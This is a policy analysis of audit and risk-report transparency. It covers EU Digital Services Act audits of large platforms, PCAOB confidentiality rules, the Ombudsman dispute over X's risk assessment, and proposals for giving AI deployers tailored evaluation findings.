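Companies publish their audit reports at the end of each year. The figures for the first two rounds come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) and a shorter article by KPMG staff, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). KPMG audits TikTok under the Act, so it has an interest in how the audits look, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports. For the third round, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes what was available on 1 December 2026, when some companies had yet to publish.

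| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Late 2026, as of 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23, with none from Temu or XNXX | Incomplete |
| Overall opinions | 16 negative, 1 positive with comments, 2 withheld | 19 negative, 1 positive with comments, 1 positive, 2 withheld | No full count yet |
| Conclusions on single duties, leaving out those withheld | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative | No full count yet |
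| Examples of withheld conclusions | 14 provisions for Facebook, 6 for TikTok | 10 provisions for X | 7 areas for Shein |

(The overall opinions for 2024 are worked out from KPMG's percentages.)

Readers learn very little from the overall opinions, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative and most services fail every year. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful and seem to show steady improvement.

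Part of that improvement may not be real, because KPMG's percentages leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor reaches a negative conclusion one year and no conclusion the next, the average improves even if the company has changed nothing. The second round also included four new services, one of which, Stripchat, received only positive conclusions.

Auditors withheld conclusions most often on duties that matter a great deal to the public. In the second round, 18% of services received no conclusion on whether they had properly assessed the risks they create, 14% received none on protecting minors, and 24% received none on their duty to give researchers access to public data. But every service received a conclusion on whether it had a contact point for officials.

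KPMG did not count redactions, and nobody else appears to have done so for any of the three rounds. The only evidence on redactions here comes from X's first two audit reports, a small sample from one company.

### Work the auditors did not do

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that in the first round of audits, the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both lists included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect minors. The European Commission was investigating both companies at the time. EY argued that it could not reach a conclusion because the investigations might produce significant evidence against Facebook that EY had not seen.

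Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, finds no basis for this in the Act. The redaction rules let a company remove sensitive passages from the public copy, but they do not let an auditor skip the work. EY could not blame Facebook either, since EY itself reported that the company had cooperated fully.

The auditors have a point, because a conclusion reached without the Commission's evidence could be wrong. But they could have run their tests, published the results and explained what evidence they had not seen. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, assessed X's handling of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating the same subject, and stated that its report was not meant to prejudge any official proceedings.

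Even when auditors reached a conclusion, they often used the company's own definition of compliance. Holznagel found that EY's criteria for Facebook consisted of the Act's wording and any definitions of terms from Facebook's management. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no place where EY told Facebook that a definition was inadequate.

This approach can miss a breach. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting on after a user chose it, but EY did not mention the problem. If EY had first asked what counts as a real choice, it might have tested whether the setting lasted.

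Holznagel accepts that the Commission's rules on audits are ambiguous about the role of the company's benchmarks. He argues that auditors should use those benchmarks to measure performance but decide for themselves what the law requires. Two auditors might then interpret the same duty differently, but this already happens. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors had checked eight platforms' duty to let users label commercial posts. The auditors understood the duty inconsistently and tested it with varying rigour, yet found all eight platforms compliant.

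The most important omission for AI audits concerns algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give an opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY did inspect YouTube's documentation and code, and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched the public description. But this shows only that YouTube described its system accurately, not whether the system promotes harmful videos. A similar disclaimer in ChatGPT's first audit would leave readers with little independent evidence about how the chatbot behaves.

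The published reports still contain facts that a short summary would probably leave out, including the companies' definitions. Readers learned that Facebook counts a decision on a complaint as timely if it takes no more than 72 hours. They also learned that Facebook's threshold for suspending users who post illegal content started at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this benchmark surprisingly lenient. Other readers can dispute that judgment because the number is public.

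### X's two auditors

X received an unusually critical audit in 2024 and a much more favourable one in 2025, after replacing FTI with the accounting firm BDO. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, argues that X changed auditors instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but it did not have to explain the change.

The table compares FTI's *Independent Audit* of X with BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*.

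| X's duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce its rules fairly | Found signs that X treated verified accounts and those with many followers differently | Positive |
| Explain what matters most in its recommendations, and why | Negative, because X's explanation covered neither | Positive, because X's documentation covered both |
| Protect minors | Negative, because X relied on the age that users entered | Positive |
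| Assess systemic risks | Found that the first assessment was late and the process not rigorous enough | No conclusion |
| Reduce systemic risks | Found X's measures ineffective | No conclusion |

Some of these differences may reflect real improvements. X could have rewritten its explanation of the recommender system between the audits, for example.

The change on minors is harder to understand. FTI had objected that X accepted the age a user entered unless it had evidence that the age was false. BDO confirmed that X removes users under 13 and does not show personalised advertisements to those under 18, but neither measure protects a 12-year-old who claims to be 30. BDO did not say whether X had introduced a better way of checking age. A parent who read only the 2025 report would see a positive conclusion and no mention of the previous year's main objection.

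Under the definition BDO used, X enforces its rules in a "diligent, objective, and proportionate manner" if it follows its own policies, so X could meet the standard by consistently applying an unfair policy. BDO also accepted that users could declare a commercial post by typing a hashtag such as "#ad", which they could have done even if X had built no labelling function.

BDO reached no conclusion on ten of the 75 requirements because the Commission had opened proceedings on them. For another 14, no relevant event had occurred, so it checked only the design of X's processes. It then gave a negative overall opinion, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any requirement. BDO explained that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". The auditors of Facebook and Instagram also faced many open investigations in that round but gave no overall opinion. A reader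 who saw only the labels would think X had done worse than Facebook and about as badly as a company that had broken several rules.

FTI was also generous when it gave X a positive conclusion on the ban on using sensitive personal data, such as religion or health, to target advertisements. X had shown it only a small sample of the terms advertisers may not use, saying the list was legally privileged. FTI also cut back its planned tests because the X employees it needed were unavailable. It still claimed a high level of assurance, which seems too strong, but it disclosed these limits, so readers can discount the conclusion.

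X had therefore kept information from the auditor before anyone wrote a report. A strict rule on redacting the public copy would not have helped, because the missing evidence was not in the full report either.

### More findings and more gaps in 2026

The third round shows that a public audit report can contain serious, specific criticism. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that reasoning. Readers can judge both arguments for themselves, which is the main purpose of a public tier, but a year of publicity had not changed Pornhub's policy.

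AliExpress, an online marketplace, rated the risk of fraud on its service as "very low". FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough. Readers can see the contrast because both documents are public.

FTI wrote all of these critical reports. Other auditors may be too lenient, but FTI's clients may also have had more to criticise, as Holznagel acknowledges in the case of X. Other firms also reach negative conclusions. In the second round, KPMG found that 43% of reports were negative on whether platforms promptly told people what they had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can test that duty by checking a sample of messages and their dates. Judging whether a recommender system harms teenagers is much harder, and a firm that avoids legal interpretation can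 easily justify not trying.

The gaps around investigations continued in 2026. KPMG said it could not assess TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating them. It had also given no conclusion on the protection of minors in the first round. An investigation can last longer than a yearly audit cycle, so the public may wait several years for an independent opinion on how well TikTok protects minors. For Shein, another marketplace, Deloitte left out seven areas and explained that the Commission's information was confidential.

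Companies have also made the reports harder to compare from year to year by changing their structure and how they score risks. Scott and Jahangir note that Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram into a single document, 45% shorter than the two together, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing, Pornhub, Shein and XVideos changed their scoring too. A reader might therefore be unable to tell whether a risk had grown since 2025, even from unredacted reports.

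### What X removed

The published copy of FTI's report blanks out the names of the audit team and the evidence FTI listed for each conclusion. Readers lose little from the missing names, but without the evidence lists they cannot tell whether FTI relied on X's internal records or mainly on what employees told it.

One redaction is hard to justify. After finding that X did not explain which criteria matter most in its recommendations, FTI drafted an explanation for X to publish. The public copy keeps the criteria for the simpler of two ranking stages, including how much users have engaged with a post and how credible its author is, but for the more complex stage it has only a list of ten blank items. X apparently redacted the information that its auditor had just recommended giving to users. If X thought spammers could exploit the list, it should have explained why the recommendation was wrong.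 Readers can still see the negative conclusion and the reason for it.

In the published copy of BDO's report, the blanks are shorter but more frequent. They usually hide whom BDO questioned or which documents and samples it inspected. In the passage on minors, for example, BDO selected something to confirm that no users under 13 had active accounts, but what it selected is blanked out. If it was a sample, readers cannot tell whether it contained 5 accounts or 5,000. They also cannot tell whether BDO had seen new evidence about age checks that would explain its disagreement with FTI. The word "confidential" replaces the required copy of the audit contract.

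Auditors can also withhold information. FTI did not attach proof of its qualifications because the report might circulate without limit, but it invited interested parties to request the proof in writing. BDO stated that its report was intended only for X, the Commission and the national coordinator, and that nobody else should use it. Auditors add such warnings to limit their liability, but this one is odd in a document that the law requires X to publish.

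In both reports, the redactions mostly hide how the auditors worked and leave their conclusions visible. The bigger gaps, which regulators face as well as the public, come from work the auditors did not do. An unredacted copy of BDO's report would still contain no conclusion on the ten requirements under investigation, and EY's full reports would still contain no opinion on the design of algorithms.

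This judgement is less certain for companies other than X, because those companies may have removed text without marking it. But the withheld conclusions and the disclaimers about algorithms appear in the auditors' own words in several companies' reports, so identifying them does not require guessing what was redacted.

If missing work is the main problem, stricter limits on redaction would improve the public reports only modestly. Holznagel wants the Commission to act against inadequate audits, either by treating them as a breach by the company or by questioning whether the auditor is qualified. He also wants it to support common auditing standards or revise its own rules. He could find these weaknesses only because the reports were public.

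### When a company can decide that it has nothing to publish

Temu and XNXX, a pornography site, had published no audit report by December 2025, but outsiders could see that the two were missing because the Commission publishes a list of the services it has designated. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, has no equivalent list. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers using such tools to have an independent auditor test them for racial and gender bias every year and to post a summary of the results. Employers do not have to file the full audit with the city.

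The employer decides whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring to fall under the law. If a job applicant finds no summary on an employer's website, the employer may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may not use such a tool.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers in the law's early months and found audit results from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The title refers to the researchers' inability to tell how many of the others had broken the law. Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8, a common threshold for spotting possible discrimination, meaning that the tool selected people from each group at more than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide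 that the law did not apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

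## Does confidentiality make reports franker, and can authorities keep it?

The auditors of the largest platforms left a good deal of work out of reports they knew would be published. Supporters of a confidential tier could argue that publication is partly to blame, because people tell auditors more, and auditors write more, when only an authority will see the report. They also assume that the authority can keep the full report secure and will use it.

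### What people tell an auditor in private

An engineer who doubts that a safety filter will hold has little to gain from telling an outsider. If her words could end up in a newspaper, it is safer to answer only what the auditor asks. A promise of confidentiality makes talking less risky, so the auditor should learn more. The auditor should also have less reason to soften the report.

Most of the reasons Homewood and colleagues list for employees' silence have little to do with the public. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or want to protect pay that depends on the company's success. They may also worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Keeping a report confidential does not protect an employee who is afraid of her manager, because the manager will probably read it.

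Secrecy is more useful against legal risk. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review could help establish negligence if it shows a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly. Keeping the report from the public makes such a lawsuit less likely, but a court could still order the company to hand it over.

The suggested remedies include anonymous reporting, private interviews, whistleblower protection and clear guidance on what staff may tell a reviewer. These would work whether or not anyone publishes the report. They protect employees from their employer, which is usually the protection that matters.

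Research on US financial audits suggests that companies likely to have weak internal controls avoid auditors known for reporting such weaknesses. An auditor who wants more clients therefore has a reason to be lenient in a public report. That reason is weaker in a private report but still exists, because the client reads the report and decides whether to rehire the auditor.

Publication can also make auditors more careful. KU News' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research, co-written by Lundstrom, on official inspections of US audit firms. When an inspection report described deficient audits, the firm faced more lawsuits. If a client later went bankrupt, for example, lawyers could point to the published deficiencies and expect a stronger case. Lundstrom considers the fear of lawsuits an important motive for good audits. That is plausible,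 but the same fear could lead an auditor to write as little as possible.

### The twelve-month rule for US audit firms

The findings of the inspections that Lundstrom studied are partly published and partly kept secret. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit US public companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. In a comparison with AI audits, the audit firm corresponds to the AI developer, and the PCAOB to both the auditor and the regulator.

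Part I of each inspection report describes failures in particular audits, and the PCAOB publishes it straight away. Part II contains any criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises its staff. The PCAOB keeps these criticisms confidential at first. According to the PCAOB's *Remediation*, the firm has 12 months to deal with them. PCAOB staff then examine what the firm has done about each criticism and advise the board whether it is enough. If the board is not satisfied, it publishes the criticisms and adds the firm to a list on its website.

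The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law behind the inspections, forbids the board from disclosing the confidential part for at least 12 months after the report first comes out, as CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Publishes Extra Guidance on Remediation Process* (2024) explains.

Researchers cannot use this scheme to test directly whether secrecy makes firms franker. Every firm gets the same 12 months of secrecy, so there is no comparison group whose criticisms were published immediately. Researchers can learn more about whether publication hurts a firm, as it must for the threat of publication to work.

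Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018) examined whether audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published their Part II criticisms, using a difference-in-difference model to compare changes at these firms with changes at other firms over the same period. Clients appeared to know what was in Part II before its release, so Buslepp and colleagues questioned earlier findings that publication gave clients new and valuable information. They suggested that the PCAOB consider releasing the information sooner, since the delay may leave some people better informed than others. If they are right, the secrecy mainly affects people who cannot ask the audit firm directly.

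Small firms may have more to fear from publication. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* examined 158 sets of criticisms published between 2004 and 2012. Among firms inspected every three years, the number of published deficiencies affected whether a firm gave up its PCAOB registration. Most dismissals by clients and resignations by audit firms happened within a year of publication. The paper concludes that disclosure motivates firms to improve, but part of the improvement could come from weak firms leaving the market. A sample of published criticisms also cannot show how many other firms fixed their problems to avoid publication, which is where the threat should have its greatest effect.

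Large firms have repeatedly ended up on the list. Ho's *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* reports that in March 2025 the PCAOB published criticisms of EY from its 2020 inspections, after doing the same for 2018 and 2019. Deloitte also had three consecutive years of published criticisms, and Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* later reported a fourth for Deloitte and for the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

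The timing of publication makes it uncertain whether large firms care about it. The 12 months are only a minimum, and Flook and Ho note in *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte for the Same Quality Control Problems* that the process can drag on while a firm negotiates with the board. The public waited more than four years for the 2020 criticisms of EY. With delays like these, the 2018 criticisms were probably still secret when inspectors returned in 2020, so EY had not yet felt the effect of the first publication when it received the third set of criticisms.

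### How far the rule carries over to AI

The largest AI developers are more like the Big Four audit firms, which include EY and Deloitte, than like a small accounting practice. The Big Four audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value, so an unhappy client has few alternatives. A business that has built its products on one developer's model may find it almost as hard to switch. The threat of publication might therefore work less well on a leading AI developer than the evidence from small audit firms suggests.

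A private period of a few weeks would also make more sense than a year, because the hypothetical developer with the leaky filter could have replaced the whole model before the year was up.

The developer could complete the six unfinished safety tests within the 12 months, and a regulator applying the US rule might accept that as a satisfactory repair. The public would then never learn that the developer had released the model without completing them. Giving a company the chance to fix problems in private suits weaknesses it can repair, but is a poor way to handle a past decision such as this release, which the company can only explain.

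The PCAOB also has legal powers that most AI evaluators lack. An audit firm can dispute the PCAOB's findings, but it cannot refuse to be inspected. Evidence from these compulsory inspections may therefore understate the need for confidentiality in voluntary reviews, where a developer can decline to take part.

### A journalist asks for X's risk assessment

The argument about candour has already come up in an EU dispute over a document that an authority was keeping secret. On 14 September 2023, X sent the European Commission its first risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. X wrote the assessment itself, but the same rules on publication and redaction apply to it as to an audit. Less than two weeks later, a journalist asked the Commission for a copy under the EU's law on public access to documents.

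In November, the Commission refused the journalist's request in order to protect X's commercial interests. It opened a formal investigation into X in December, and the following June it refused the journalist again. This time it relied on a "general presumption" of non-disclosure, a doctrine from the EU courts that lets an institution withhold a whole category of documents without checking each one for passages it could release. The courts have accepted such presumptions for merger reviews and State aid cases, among others.

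The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, whose staff inspected the report. In the November 2025 *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the Ombudsman called the use of the presumption maladministration. The main argument was that the Act requires X to publish the report, even during an investigation, and lets X remove only certain information. The Ombudsman therefore considered it unreasonable to treat the whole report as sensitive, and said the Commission should have looked for the parts it could release.

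The two sides exchanged arguments for about 18 months. The main ones were these:

| The Commission's argument | The Ombudsman's answer |
|---|---|
| Investigations under the Act resemble competition cases, in which outsiders have no right to see the file | The rules in those cases put secrecy first, while the Act emphasises transparency and makes platforms publish these reports |
| Releasing the report early would deprive X of its right to redact it | The Commission can consult X before releasing anything |
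| Public reactions could interfere with the independent audit | Platforms may publish before the audit ends, and the Commission had already publicised details of its own investigation |
| Platforms would trust the Commission less and become reluctant to cooperate | The law obliges them to cooperate, and the Commission can fine them if they do not |
| Wanting to scrutinise X's compliance is a private interest | The services can enable serious violations of rights, which concern society as a whole |

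The row on cooperation is another version of the candour claim. In its reply of March 2025, the European Commission said that early release could "discourage the providers from including certain information" in their reports. But platforms already know that most of a risk assessment will become public. Releasing it through a records request would change the timing and give officials a say in the redactions, and it is not obvious why either change would lead a company to leave out a risk.

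The Ombudsman's answer is strong for existing records, because officials can demand the list of 40 safety tests and their end dates, and fine a developer that hides them. Legal duties are less effective at drawing out unwritten opinions, such as the engineer's doubts about the filter. The Commission gave no example of a platform that had held something back, so its warning is still a prediction.

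X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the deadline for doing so. The journalist objected that key parts were missing, and the Ombudsman asked the European Commission to consider releasing them. The Commission declined and said it had not contested X's redactions.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 7 May 2026 with her *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), which confirmed the finding of maladministration. As MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes, such findings are not legally binding. The journalist still had only the version that X had chosen to publish, more than two and a half years after his request. Meanwhile, the Commission had written the presumption into its own rules on access to documents. When the Ombudsman made her recommendation, two cases challenging those rules were before the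 EU's General Court, whose judgment would be binding.

### What the Commission did with the report

The Commission opened its investigation about three months after receiving X's report, which it was withholding from release. It did so partly because of what the report contained, and it suspected that X had failed to assess some of its risks diligently. An authority with a full report can therefore start a case fairly quickly, but finishing one takes longer. In October 2024, the Commission told the Ombudsman that its preliminary findings covered only some of the issues.

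The Commission's guidance did not say whether anyone checks a company's redactions, but the Commission also told the Ombudsman that its officials do. Once a platform publishes its report, they examine the public version and make a "substantive assessment" of what the platform removed. Outsiders cannot tell how thorough this check is. The Ombudsman pointed out that she could not review the Commission's assessment of X's redactions because the Commission had not shared it.

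The Commission's two positions are in some tension. It told the Ombudsman that if X failed to respond to a consultation, officials would have to decide which passages were too sensitive to release, which could provoke legal challenges and harm their dialogue with platforms. Yet officials must make much the same judgement when they decide whether a company has redacted too much. Checking a company's redactions is easier than redacting a report from scratch, but officials who can check redactions should also be able to make them.

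Checking one prominent company's redactions is also easier than checking every report each year, because each audited service produces several documents. The AI Office, which the EU code's lead drafters considered understaffed in 2025, faces a similar problem with Model Reports.

### When the regulator changes

A regulator may lose capacity after companies come to rely on it. Since early 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether these changes affected the inspection reports published that August.

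The reports showed a remarkable improvement. These are the shares of inspected audits in which the PCAOB found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion:

| Inspection year | Big Four together | EY |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%. The post puts the odds that chance explains the overall drop from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. It also raises the possibility that inspectors changed which audits they chose to examine, which the calculation does not rule out.

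The firms may have improved. The post expresses doubt, partly because the PCAOB published a staff study to explain a smaller improvement the year before but nothing comparable this time. The report dates are also odd. All four reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the report on EY was dated two months after those on Deloitte and KPMG. Firms see a draft and have 30 days to challenge it, and they can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The board or the SEC might have removed findings that the staff proposed.

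The post presents this as speculation. Outsiders can hardly confirm it, because US law keeps the drafts, the firms' objections and the board's replies secret. Congress could demand answers and the firms' clients can ask for them, but investors and journalists have no such access. A rule meant to protect the inspected firms therefore also protects the regulator from questions about its own decisions. An AI regulator that softened a finding under political pressure would be just as hard to catch if it alone held the full report.

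The inspection scheme may change soon. In August 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released staff papers on reforming its inspection reports and the process for fixing problems, but the board has not approved any of their ideas.

The PCAOB has also failed to keep information confidential. In 2017, it emerged that confidential inspection information had leaked from the PCAOB to KPMG, one of the firms it inspects. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, finds that clients left KPMG at a higher rate after the leak became public. The information went to the inspected company, which could use it to prepare for the inspectors, whereas people who worry about sending AI audit reports to the government usually have hackers or rival developers in mind.

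Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The figure shows that the risk is real, but not how likely any one reviewer or authority is to cause a leak. Homewood and colleagues recommend logging which files each reviewer opens and limiting access by role, and a government office could do both too.

### Trusted intermediaries bound to secrecy

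A more ambitious idea would create an expert body that can see everything about an AI system but may not reveal its secrets. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this "qualified transparency", a term from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. The body would inspect and test AI systems on the public's behalf, so companies could no longer use trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny altogether.

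Under EU law, a trade secret must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and belong to someone who has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The law expressly allows rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities in the public interest. A developer could therefore give an authority its training methods and still take legal action against a competitor who stole them.

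Söderlund argues that the EU AI Act already creates such intermediaries by giving oversight bodies broad access to information under a duty of confidentiality. These bodies need technical and legal expertise, an understanding of how AI affects society, impartiality, and the power to enforce the rules. Söderlund finds that the Act provides for all of these but doubts they will be enough in practice. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in sensitive public decisions, will mostly assess their own compliance, national authorities will have a great deal to supervise, and some systems are hard to understand even with full access.

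The proposal has a clear advantage over voluntary reviews and the Illinois law because an intermediary with a legal right to see everything could tell a developer that its main conclusion is wrong without risking the intermediary's own access.

The weakness of an intermediary is that the public has to trust it. The PCAOB is close to the kind Söderlund describes. It has expert staff, extensive access, a duty of secrecy and the power to enforce its rules, yet outsiders still cannot tell whether its latest reports reflect better audits or a more lenient board. An intermediary for AI could reduce this problem by publishing figures on its own work, such as how many reports it read in full, how many redactions it rejected and how many findings it dropped between the draft and the final version. The last figure would do much to settle the argument about the Big Four without revealing any client's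 secrets.

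## Do deployers need a version of their own?

An expert body that keeps developers' secrets could reassure the public, but it would not tell a company building a school tutor whether to add its own filter. The company has to decide that itself, even though it did not build the model and cannot fully inspect it. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot on a ready-made language model. The supplier is unlikely to give the hospital full access to the model's configuration, but the hospital is still responsible for how it processes personal data.

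Many organisations depend on AI that someone else developed. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function.

### What EU law gives businesses

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide information to companies that intend to build AI systems on them. The information must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers may still protect their trade secrets, and the duty does not cover open-source models unless they have systemic risk. The provision does not require developers to inform businesses that only use a finished product.

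The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information a developer must give companies that build its model into their products. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture, size and licence, and the technical means of integrating it. The developer must also describe the data it used for training and testing, including where the data came from, but it need not share any test results.

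Developers that sign the EU's code of practice can use its *Model Documentation Form*, which has tick boxes showing who should receive each item.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To at least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |
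| How the developer obtained and selected its data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |

Developers should give companies their items without being asked, while the authorities have to request theirs and explain why they need them. But the items chosen for companies don't always meet their needs. A company building a tool to screen job applicants would have good reason to ask how the developer looked for bias, but only the authorities can get that answer through the form. The form has no entry for test results, which developers of the most advanced models report to the AI Office in their confidential Model Reports.

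The code's transparency rules, in Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, require signatories to provide, on request, any additional information that a company needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Signatories normally have 14 days to respond. The tutoring company could ask how often the filter misses requests about self-harm, and the developer would struggle to argue that this is not a limitation. It might claim confidentiality instead, although a miss rate reveals little about how a filter works. The bigger problem is that a company unaware of the weakness may not think to ask.

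For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 13* goes further. It requires instructions for use that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing, and any known circumstances that could affect them. The instructions must also cover foreseeable risks, human oversight and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The test findings come from the company that supplies the system, not from an auditor.

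If the school tutor counts as high-risk, the tutoring company will have to write these instructions for schools. It could then tell the model's developer that it needs the filter's results to meet its own legal duties. Article 53(1)(b) is supposed to make meeting those duties possible.

Schools will have to wait, though, because the high-risk rules apply only from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Until the high-risk rules apply, the documents that EU law guarantees to businesses mainly describe the product.

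### No separate version under the DSA or in Illinois

The Digital Services Act and the Illinois audit law give deployers only the public version. A large customer might negotiate access to more under a non-disclosure agreement, but a single school probably could not.

Even an unredacted report might not help deployers much. The EU audit will cover ChatGPT, not the products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The Illinois audit concerns catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't cover a filter that misses requests about self-harm.

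### Five versions of one report

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most complete scheme for giving deployers their own version. Licensed private evaluators, called independent verification organisations, would check AI systems against set criteria. An oversight body would decide who qualifies and review the quality of their work. Each evaluation would provide information for five kinds of disclosure.

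| Version | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full findings | The assessed company and the oversight body, plus the relevant regulator or court where the company needs to take corrective action | The whole report and record, including confidential information |
| Case-specific findings | An arbitrator handling a dispute over access, or a panel of other evaluators reviewing a contested finding | The parts that bear on the dispute |
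| Findings on deployment and use | The developer and the deployer, and also insurers and buyers | What concerns each party's own system and responsibilities, without the other's secrets |
| Anonymous aggregate findings | Policymakers and the bodies that set standards, certify evaluators and validate methods | Recurring failures, system performance, measurement tools and trends in evaluators' work |
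| Public assurance statement | Everyone | What the evaluation covered, the overall result and the limitations |

The fund that pays the evaluators would receive no findings, because knowing the results might affect its impartiality. Regulators and courts would have to meet the same security standards as evaluators before seeing the full record.

The version for deployers works best when the evaluator examines the deployer's own system. If an evaluator tested the school tutor, the tutoring company would learn how the model performs with its pupils without seeing the developer's trade secrets. The paper is less clear about an evaluation of the model alone. The developer might have thousands of customers with untested products, many of which will never be tested. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening may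 need an outside evaluation. The other customers might have only the public statement, which would give the limitations but not necessarily advice on dealing with them.

A deployer may also be unable to supply what an auditor needs. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on research by Escher, Banovic and Green, describe how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its algorithmic system. When the state's auditors asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely data, which impeded later audits.

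Mistakes at this agency can do serious harm. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes MiDAS, the automated fraud-detection system that the agency introduced in 2013. Michigan's Auditor General reviewed more than 22,000 fraud determinations and found that 93% involved no actual fraud. A class action ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people. (Kalkar and colleagues do not say whether the failed data requests concerned MiDAS.)

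The auditors needed the underlying data, so sending the agency a tailored summary would not have solved this problem. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require developers to share information directly with whoever evaluates a deployed system. They compare this loosely to Article 53(1)(b), but the EU provision requires developers to give information to companies that build on a model, not to those companies' auditors, and its minimum list contains no test results. If the evaluator still could not get enough evidence, it would report that as a finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding data.

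The scheme is still a proposal. Many of the bodies it relies on do not exist yet, and the paper acknowledges that there is no tested consensus on how much protection proprietary information needs.

### A notice for the school tutor

The hypothetical developer with the leaky filter and unfinished tests could send its customers a notice like the one below, which adds more invented details.

| Entry | Text of the notice |
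|---|---|
| Version examined | Version 4.1, with the standard filter switched on |
| Finding | The filter let through 48 of 400 harmful requests about self-harm (12%). All were single messages in English. |
| Uses affected | Tutors, companions and other products in which children or distressed people can type freely |
| Uses probably not affected | Sorting invoices and similar work with no open conversation |
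| What to change | Add a second filter for self-harm, or switch off open conversation until the developer has repaired the first one |
| What remains untested | Version 4.2, and the subjects of six unfinished safety tests, including long conversations and other languages |
| Next update | After the auditor has retested the repaired filter |

Most of these entries resemble those in the record that Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to keep with each finding. That record covers the version, the permitted and excluded uses, the people affected and anything left out of the review, but not advice on what to change. The developer should probably write that advice and the auditor check it, because an auditor who designs a fix may later have to judge whether it worked. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling such advice to the companies they evaluate.

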